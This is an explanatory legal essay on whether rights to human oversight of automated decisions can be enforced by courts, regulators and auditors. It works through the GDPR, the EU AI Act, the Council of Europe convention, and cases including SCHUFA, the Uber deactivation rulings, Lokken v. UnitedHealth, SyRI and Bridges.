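# Whether a right to human oversight of AI decisions can be enforced by courts, regulators and independent auditors

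## What a right to human oversight promises and what would make it enforceable

A right to human oversight of AI decisions is a legal promise that a person will supervise automated decisions about someone's loan, job, benefits or account, or re-examine them on request. For example, a woman in Dublin applies online for a loan. The bank's software reads her form, fetches her score from a credit bureau, compares it with a threshold and rejects her application in under a minute. The refusal email gives no reason and names no person to contact. What can she demand, and should she go to the bank, the credit bureau or the company that built the software?

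The idea of a right to human oversight is older than current AI. A French statute of January 1978 forbade courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*), and an EU directive of 1995 widened this into a general right. Legislators have since written human oversight into more laws and many statements of principle, but they have been less clear about who checks compliance. The enforcement gap is the difference between a stated duty of human oversight and any institution's ability to verify and compel it. Its size depends first on what exactly the law has promised.

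Three different promises have similar names. A ban on solely automated decisions forbids a bank to refuse an applicant by software alone. A decision is solely automated if nobody with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result took part in it. A right to human review allows the bank to refuse her by software alone, but entitles her to have a person with the power to change the decision examine it afterwards. A duty of human oversight requires organisations to arrange an AI system so that competent people can monitor it, override its output and stop it. The bank could fully meet this duty without anyone looking at her application.

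### GDPR Article 22: did a person take part?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), contains both the ban and the right to review. Its first paragraph gives people a right to be free of decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affect them. It expressly covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether they will repay a loan.

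Article 22 therefore applies only to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the Dublin applicant need not argue about it, because Recital 71 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble (EUR-Lex) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. She may also have a claim against a credit bureau. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Rijo notes that this brought credit bureaus within Article 22.

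Most disputes are about the meaning of "solely" in Article 22. If the word is read literally, one click by one employee would take the refusal outside the article. Europe's data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that enforce data protection law in each country, rejected that reading in joint guidelines of 2017. They said that human involvement has to be meaningful, and that an employee who formally approves every score without examining it does not count. But guidelines are not legislation, and the word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated "where it is carried out without human intervention", which the bank could quote to argue that its employee's click was enough.

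The authorities also treated paragraph 1 of Article 22 as a prohibition, a reading the European Commission later tried to change. Under a prohibition, the bank breaks the law as soon as its software refuses someone without a valid exception, whether or not that person ever complains. If the article gives only a right to object, the bank has done nothing wrong until the applicant finds out and objects.

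Paragraph 2 then takes back much of what paragraph 1 gives. The ban does not apply in these cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how to use the data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

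A bank will argue that a loan is a contract and that it cannot offer loans online without instant decisions. That argument is open to dispute, because automation may be merely cheaper rather than necessary. If the argument succeeds, or if the applicant ticked a consent box, the bank may lawfully let software refuse her the loan.

In exchange, paragraph 3 gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. This right to human review has two limits. First, it covers only the contract and consent exceptions. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, as one might for tax or benefits, the person affected depends on whatever safeguards that statute contains. Second, it applies only to solely automated decisions, so if a bank employee took a meaningful part in the refusal, Article 22 does not entitle the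 applicant to a review. Recital 71 extends the safeguards to all the exceptions and adds a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals guide the reading of a law and do not create duties of their own.

Paragraph 4 narrows the exceptions for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. These decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and in either case only with suitable safeguards. All of this remains the law in the EU. The United Kingdom kept the same text after Brexit but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records.

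### AI Act Articles 14 and 26: could a person have intervened?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for assessing creditworthiness and tools used in employment decisions, education and the administration of justice. The Act splits this duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the Dublin loan, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the bank.

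Article 14 sets out the provider's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

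Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Experiments suggest that awareness alone may not be enough. Overseers must also be free to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or not to use the system at all. They also need a stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state.

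These are all capabilities, and the provider must supply them only "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires anyone to act in an individual case. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

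The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's share of the duties, as deployer. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, tell people when a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them, and cooperate with the authorities. They are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources.

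A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 of the AI Act, so the applicant's complaint about poor monitoring may depend on banking rules she doesn't know. She also can't rely on Article 26 yet. For credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses, it applies only from 2 December 2027, after a postponement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

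Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the GDPR and the AI Act call for structurally different kinds of human involvement, distinguished by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene.

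The bank may comply fully with the AI Act and still make decisions that are solely automated on the gate reading. Suppose a credit officer watches refusals and can stop any of them before the email goes out, but lets one through. On the gate reading, that refusal was solely automated because it would have gone out even if the officer had been away.

Suppose instead that an officer must approve each refusal before the bank sends it, but sees only the score and has no authority to depart from it. Baum and Laux would call this a gate, since they count a mandatory sign-off as one "however routine". The bank still fails Article 26, because its overseer lacks authority, and it also fails Article 22 if a court follows the 2017 guidelines. A third arrangement, in which the officer reviews the week's refusals every Friday, could correct the software for later applicants but would do nothing for the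 woman whose refusal went out on Monday.

The two laws therefore require different proof. Under Article 22, an investigator has to reconstruct who did what with one application on one day, whereas under Article 14 the investigator has to establish that someone was able to override the system. That ability can exist without ever being used, or be missing without anyone noticing. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that Article 14 requires that someone have this ability, not that they be present, and that outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the bank appointed and trained an overseer. That seems somewhat overstated, since outsiders could also check the logs to see whether overseers ever depart from the software's output. But a training certificate is poor evidence that anyone could have caught a bad refusal.

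Another approach is to judge oversight by its results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene where necessary, and measures its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so. Its test is more demanding than Article 14, which obliges providers to make effective oversight possible and aims to reduce risk, but sets no level of risk reduction that a bank or a software company must reach.

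### Principles and a treaty

Outside these two laws, most promises of human oversight bind nobody directly. The best known are the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* calls on "AI actors" to put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The OECD says a 2024 revision added mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. *Evolving with innovation*, an article on that revision, counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse the principles, including the EU. Endorsement is a political commitment, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though members are expected to do their best to implement them.

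UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence also calls for human oversight and has the same weakness. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, lists it among the frameworks that cannot create legal obligations. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, is probably the closest in wording to what the Dublin applicant wants. It stated that people should be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate and reach a person who can quickly consider and remedy a problem. It was expressly non-binding, so an American in her position could not have sued to enforce it.

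The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, has drafted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which will bind the states that ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 8 obliges each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements". Article 14 is more useful to individuals because it requires states to ensure that people affected by an AI system get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" the system, and can complain to a competent authority.

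Even so, the convention places its duties on governments, not banks. It applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party declares how it will address the risks. In its declaration, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU states that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors through the AI Act. For a private loan in Dublin, the convention would therefore apply mostly through Articles 14 and 26 of that Act. The duty to provide remedies also applies only as far as a state's existing international obligations require and its legal system allows. Follow-up consists largely of periodic reports to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations.

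The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, still listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's.

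### What an enforceable right needs

A promise of human oversight can be binding law and still be unenforceable in practice. For someone to be able to compel it, at least the following have to be in place:

1. a definite duty, precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a breach has occurred;
2. an identified duty-bearer;
3. notice to the person affected;
4. someone entitled to complain;
5. access to evidence;
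6. a body with power to order change;
7. a remedy that is worth having.

The Dublin case can fail at any of these points. The duty is clear at the extremes. If nobody at the bank looked at the application, the refusal was solely automated, and the only remaining question is whether an exception applies. If an officer spent twenty minutes on her file and could have approved the loan, the refusal was not solely automated. But neither law sets a review time that would settle the case of an officer who spent forty seconds.

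The duty-bearer is mostly easier to identify under Article 22. It is the bank and, after *SCHUFA*, possibly the credit bureau. Under the AI Act, the bank and the software company may each hold the other responsible, and both could be partly right. The bank may object that the software offers no practical way to override a score. The software company may answer that it specified an override procedure for the bank to run, as Article 14 permits. The bank may reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff.

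Notice may well be the weakest point, because the applicant has an email but does not know how the bank reached its decision. The GDPR requires controllers to disclose that they use automated decision-making of this kind and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. In practice, Rijo writes, most people discover such a decision by requesting their own data, which means they must already suspect something. The AI Act will oblige the bank to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, but not to tell her in that notice whether a human looked at her case. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that people who cannot see why a decision went against them cannot challenge it.

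If she does find out, she can complain to the data protection authority under the GDPR or go straight to court. The power to sue without waiting for a regulator is known as a private right of action. The AI Act lets more people complain. Under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices compliance with the Act, even if they were not affected themselves. But the article promises only that the authority will take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, not that it will rule on her loan.

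The bank holds nearly all the evidence. Under recital 74 of the GDPR, controllers should be able to demonstrate that they comply, and under recital 82 they should show their processing records on request, though to the supervisory authority and not to the applicant. The applicant herself has a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A deployer must explain the role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, since it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output even where a person was involved. But the explanation is the bank's own account, and the logs that might contradict it need to be kept for only six months unless other law requires longer. If her access request and then her complaint are handled slowly, the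 logs could be gone before the complaint is resolved.

Someone must also have the power to act. Courts can decide her individual claim and bind the bank. If a public body made the decision, they can also carry out judicial review, which tests whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. Regulators can open an investigation without waiting for her to act, demand documents, and order changes or impose fines. Auditors can test a whole system against stated criteria, which neither courts nor regulators do routinely. An audit is independent if the auditor neither built the system nor uses it. But auditors cannot order the bank to do anything, and their findings have force only if a court, a regulator or a contract gives it to them.

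Even if the applicant proves that software alone refused her and that the bank ignored her request for review, Article 22 entitles her to human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, not to the loan. An officer may review her file properly and lawfully refuse her again. Or the officer may glance at the same score and confirm it, and she would then have to show that the officer had not really reviewed her case.

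## The case for letting individuals sue

The Dublin applicant would need the bank's records, and probably the officer's account, to show that the officer had not really reviewed her case. A regulator could collect both, but it might prefer to work on a bigger case. A court has to decide any claim she properly brings, and that is the simplest argument for a right she can enforce herself.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) set out the academic case for letting individuals challenge AI decisions. At the time, most American proposals for regulating AI relied on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right alongside these, based on due process, the principle that someone facing a serious decision is entitled to know the reasons and to answer them. They saw merit in applying this right to companies as well as governments.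 As examples to draw on, they looked at schemes in which companies already handle large numbers of challenges, such as the procedure in US law for disputing a credit card charge.

The Dublin case shows why audits might not be enough. Suppose an auditor finds that the bank's software refuses one creditworthy applicant in a hundred, and considers that a good result. The refused applicant still has no loan, and nobody has looked at her file. A right to contest the decision would make the bank look at it, but the bank could do so carelessly if it faced no lawsuit. A right to contest therefore probably needs to be backed by a right to sue.

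Campaigners also have tactical reasons for going to court. The Vienna organisation noyb, founded by the privacy lawyer Max Schrems, backs individual complaints in the hope of rulings that apply well beyond them. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) in Britain and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, wanted ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers what the software had counted against them, so that the drivers could respond.

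### SCHUFA: who makes the decision?

OQ, the claimant in the *SCHUFA* case, was refused a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how much each one counted, because it regarded them as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

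In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on that score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term, and that a score affects someone significantly if a poor one leads lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, could tell OQ that it had decided nothing and so owed her no explanation. The lender would owe her one but generally would not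 have the information to give it. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which knows how it calculated the score.

The Court also confirmed the data protection authorities' view that Article 22 is a prohibition, and it rejected SCHUFA's argument that courts may check only whether a regulator has processed a complaint. If a regulator rejects a person's complaint, that person can have a court review the decision in full. Without this right, OQ's case would have ended in 2020, when the Hesse regulator rejected the complaint.

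However, the ruling is narrower than it first appears. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because the Wiesbaden court had found as fact that banks almost always refused applicants with insufficient scores. Another credit bureau could argue that its customers also look at income or savings and often depart from the score. To rely on *SCHUFA* against her own credit bureau, the Dublin applicant would have to show how the bank uses the bureau's scores.

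The Court also did not declare credit scoring unlawful, because Article 22's exceptions still apply. A German statute might have authorised scoring under those exceptions, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what must a company explain?

*SCHUFA* established that a credit bureau may owe people an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. That question reached the Court because an Austrian mobile operator refused to give CK a contract costing €10 a month. Few people would go to court over a contract that small, and CK had to go repeatedly.

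The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company appealed and lost. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had told her little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", too little for her to understand her score.

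That decision became final and enforceable, but the company gave CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation. CK then sued for enforcement, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, and the value the company had assigned her for each factor. It also included scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

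CK had good reason to want such a check. The information the company had given her showed very good credit, but it had assessed her for the mobile operator as unable to afford €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company might explain, for example, that the same customer would have passed with a different address. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

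The Court tied this right closely to the right to contest a decision, which supports Kaminski and Urban's view that contesting a decision needs its own procedures. But a clear explanation can still be false. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the real assessment and the favourable one it had shown CK. It did not adopt the expert's list, however, so a claimant who suspects a false explanation may still need a court or regulator to check it.

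Austrian courts soon applied the ruling. Rijo reports that in May 2025 one court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with the ruling.

### The Amsterdam rulings: was the human review real?

The Court did not have to decide in either case whether a person had been meaningfully involved, because nobody disputed that software had produced the scores. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that question in April 2023, in three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

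The groups of claimants were small. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, four drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts, six sought data from Uber, and three sought it from Ola. Most of them worked in Britain. Worker Info Exchange brought the appeal in support of ADCU members and a driver in Portugal.

Uber argued that the deactivations were not solely automated because its staff had reviewed what the software flagged. The first court accepted this, but the appeal court found on the facts that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers. The decisions were therefore solely automated and fell within Article 22. The equivalent in the Dublin case would be to examine what the officer did as well as the officer's signature.

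The lack of evidence of real review seems to have counted heavily against Uber. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation judgment, notes that there were no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. This suggests that other courts could test a company's claim that its staff really review decisions by asking for some cases in which they did.

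But accounts of the outcome differ. The WageIndicator summary also states that one cannot conclude that the deactivations were solely automated, which contradicts Fountain Court Chambers' account. A court later penalised Uber for failing to explain automated decisions, which fits the Fountain Court account better. But the penalties concerned only two of the four drivers, so the appeal court may not have reached the same conclusion about all four.

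The two data cases covered more of the drivers' daily work. The Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and averaged their ratings. The Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability score". The court treated several of these operations as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating prices. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, Metikoš (2023) concluded that the court had largely granted the requests, with major consequences for the right to an explanation. A driver who has not been dismissed may therefore still be able to use Article 22.

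Uber did not promptly hand over the information after losing in court. In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that it had still not complied in the case of two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, with a further €4,000 accruing each day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Personnel Today reported that the judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked, and did not consider uncapped penalties disproportionate.

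### Lokken v. UnitedHealth: a promise in the contract

All these claimants relied on the GDPR. In the pending US case *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the claimants argue that the insurer broke its own promise that people would make the decisions. This argument does not require a law on human oversight.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* by Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry. In November 2023 his estate and others sued in a federal court in Minnesota. The patients were insured through Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US public health insurance programme for older people.

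The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors. The program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. Employees allegedly had to follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs. In this litigation, UnitedHealth has denied any use of nH Predict. Its insurance documents did not mention AI and stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about members' care.

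Medicare patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process, so that no case could reach a judge. Courts assume such allegations are true at this stage. Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from the requirement in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

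Tunheim nevertheless dismissed five of the seven claims. The federal Medicare Act regulates how these insurers decide on coverage, and it overrides state laws on the same subject. A court therefore could not use state law to judge whether relying on nH Predict was reasonable. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because they raise the simpler question of whether UnitedHealth acted as it had said it would in its own documents.

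It may be hard to tell whether clinical staff made the decision if a nurse signs every denial but must keep close to the program's estimate. The contract does not clearly settle this, and a court would have to distinguish real review from a rubber stamp, much as the Amsterdam judges did. A similar lawsuit against the insurer Cigna shows how hard this could be, since a doctor did sign in that kind of case. Potter reports an allegation that Cigna's doctors could use software to reject claims in batches, at about one a second.

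The plaintiffs now have a good chance of finding out what UnitedHealth's staff did. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records are much stronger evidence than an explanation the company writes about itself.

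There is no verdict yet. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the claims review they had paid for. If the court accepts this theory, members might recover something without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that companies have filed with a regulator.

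The main weakness of the contract route is that the insurer wrote the promise and can change it in future policies. It could disclose that software helps make coverage decisions, or not specify who makes them. Even if the *Lokken* claims succeed completely, later customers might have no promise to enforce.

### What the claimants won, and who else gained

| Case | Result so far | Time taken | Who else can use the result |
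|---|---|---|---|
| *SCHUFA* | A ruling that a credit score can be a decision under Article 22 | Just over five years from OQ's complaint to the EU ruling | People in the EU whose lenders draw strongly on a score |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A ruling on what the company must explain to CK | More than five years from the Austrian decision in her favour to the EU ruling | People in the EU who ask for the logic of an automated decision |
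| Uber deactivations | An order for information, then penalties over two drivers | Six months from the order to the penalties | Other workers, mainly as an example to cite |
| *Lokken* | Two surviving claims and access to internal documents | Three years since filing, with trial about a year away | Other members, if the court approves a class |

None of these rulings gave claimants what they originally wanted. They did not get OQ a loan or CK a phone contract. SCHUFA said it had already erased OQ's disputed score by the time the case reached Luxembourg. The Uber penalties are the only money in the table, and they were for failing to obey the court, not for the deactivations.

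Supporters of individual lawsuits argue that one ruling can bind a whole industry. For the two EU judgments, this is a good answer to the fair criticism that such cases are small in scale. The Court's interpretation of the GDPR binds courts throughout the EU, so OQ's complaint changed the legal position of credit bureaus she had never dealt with. The argument is a weaker answer to the equally fair criticism that lawsuits are slow. Someone who needs a loan this year gains little from a ruling that arrives in five years, although later claimants will not have to argue the same point again.

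Later decisions give the reply some support. PPC Land (2026) reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, nearly two years after the EU ruling. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. If the reasoning in *SCHUFA* can apply to a solar company, it could plausibly apply to landlords and phone operators.

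In the Berlin case, however, the court upheld a regulator's order rather than deciding an individual's lawsuit. Austria's data protection authority likewise ruled certain automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 in a case that began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Individual cases seem good at establishing what the law means, but applying it to companies that nobody has sued may depend more on regulators.

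The reply is weaker still for the other two cases. The Amsterdam judgments depended partly on what Uber could show about its reviews, and a platform with better records might win. Tunheim's order let two claims against one insurer proceed because of the wording of its documents, and other American courts do not have to follow it. Potter notes that Humana, another large insurer, faces a class action on nearly identical facts, but those plaintiffs will have to prove their own case.

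Legislators can also undo a ruling by changing the law it interprets. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22 to let companies choose a fully automated decision even where a human alternative was available. The article remains unchanged for now, but the legal position that OQ spent five years establishing depends on its current wording.

A figure in the *Lokken* complaint should concern supporters of individual claims. Potter explains that the 90% "error rate" press reports often attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The true error rate could be much lower, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if even a modest fraction of the other denials were wrong, most people with a good claim never made one.

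## The case for judicial review of public bodies

Each patient's appeal concerns one denial, so it does little for patients who never appeal. A claim against a public body can help more people. If a welfare office had refused the Dublin applicant a benefit, she could have asked a court whether the office's whole system was lawful, and a ruling against the system could have helped everyone it had assessed.

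Supporters of judicial review argue that it needs no new right to human oversight. Legislation gives powers to particular officials, and courts have long required those officials to use their own judgment, find out what they need to know, stay within their powers and, in many cases, give reasons. An official who leaves a decision to software may break several of these rules.

### What courts already require of officials

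Sales (2025), a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, went through these rules for government lawyers in *AI and Public Law*. For example, suppose a statute lets a council's housing officer decide who gets emergency housing, and the council buys software that scores the applicants.

The council first needs the legal power to use software in making the decision. English law allows civil servants to take many decisions in a minister's name, but Sales warned against assuming that this permission also covers a machine. This matters little if the software only advises the officer, but if the software decides and the officer only monitors the process, the council may have handed the software a decision that the statute reserved for a person.

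The officer must also keep an open mind. Officials may follow a general policy, but one who refuses to consider a case that does not fit it unlawfully "fetters" their discretion. For example, a woman who has just fled a violent partner might score badly because the software has no local records for her. The officer must be able to notice this and depart from the score. In Sales's view, using the software could be lawful if the officer exercises real oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. This is close to the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement, but it comes from much older judge-made law.

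A related rule requires officials to consider what the statute makes relevant and to ignore what it does not. An officer who looks only at the score may miss facts that the statute requires them to weigh. A score from software that the council bought to predict rent arrears may be irrelevant to whether someone is in danger.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though statute or fairness often requires them. Judges distrust reasons that officials write after someone has sued. But *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law forum AUSPUBLAW, points out that generative AI can write plausible reasons before anyone sues. A well-written refusal letter may therefore no longer be good evidence that the officer thought about the case.

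Most of this is still prediction. Sales's example of an unlawful rubber stamp was a Home Secretary who adopted other people's advice, and he said only that unsupervised software "may" be unlawful. English courts have had few chances to decide the question. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, more than five years passed between the country's two main rulings on AI in public decisions.

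### SyRI: a human check that nobody could inspect

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked files from bodies such as municipalities and the tax administration, and the law allowed it to draw on 17 categories of data. The system gave people points for each risk indicator and picked out those who scored above a threshold. Inspectorate staff removed false positives before the government filed a "risk report" marking someone as worth investigating.

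A group of civil rights organisations sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They argued that SyRI broke Article 22 of the GDPR because removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court gave no opinion on that argument and decided the case on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life.

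The government had refused to disclose the risk model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It assured the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but the court could not check this. The court also worried that the system might make biased links, for instance to an immigration background, and could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. It found the staff's check insufficient because the method of final selection was secret and the people concerned were not told about it. On this reasoning, even a careful check would probably have failed, because nobody outside the inspectorate could have confirmed that it was careful.

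The court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. It rejected the claims of two individuals as inadmissible but ruled on those of several campaign groups, so nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged them. This was valuable because the law did not require the government to tell people about a risk report about them. The case was a civil claim against the state, not judicial review in the English sense, though the court's role was much the same.

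### Bridges: a human check that did not answer the complaint

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its trial of live facial recognition. The software compared faces in a crowd with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. The police used it about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. An alert led to a stop only if two people, at least one of them a police officer, decided to act on it.

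Bridges lost in the lower court, which called this human check "an important failsafe". In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds. It held that the police had left individual officers too much discretion over where to use the technology and whom to put on the watchlist, and that their data protection assessment was deficient. They had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes.

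The Court of Appeal rejected the police's best answer to the equality claim, which was that an officer checked each match. The equality duty concerns what an authority must find out before and while it applies a policy, so checking individual matches could not satisfy it. People also make mistakes, particularly when they identify strangers. Bridges complained that the police had never investigated whether the software was biased, and an officer comparing two photographs could not correct that failure.

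The police offered figures showing that 208 of 290 alerts in about a year were false. The error rate was 82% for alerts about women and 66% for alerts about men, and the officer who compiled the figures saw no bias in them. The court considered this insufficient because, to test for bias, the police also needed to know the sex and race of everyone who passed the camera without triggering an alert, and the system had deleted that data to protect privacy. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable, but held that it did not excuse a public authority from its own duty.

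Bridges won without clear evidence that the software was biased, because the police had not checked whether it was. The court granted a declaration that they had acted unlawfully. It did not ban the technology, and it found that the effect on Bridges himself was proportionate.

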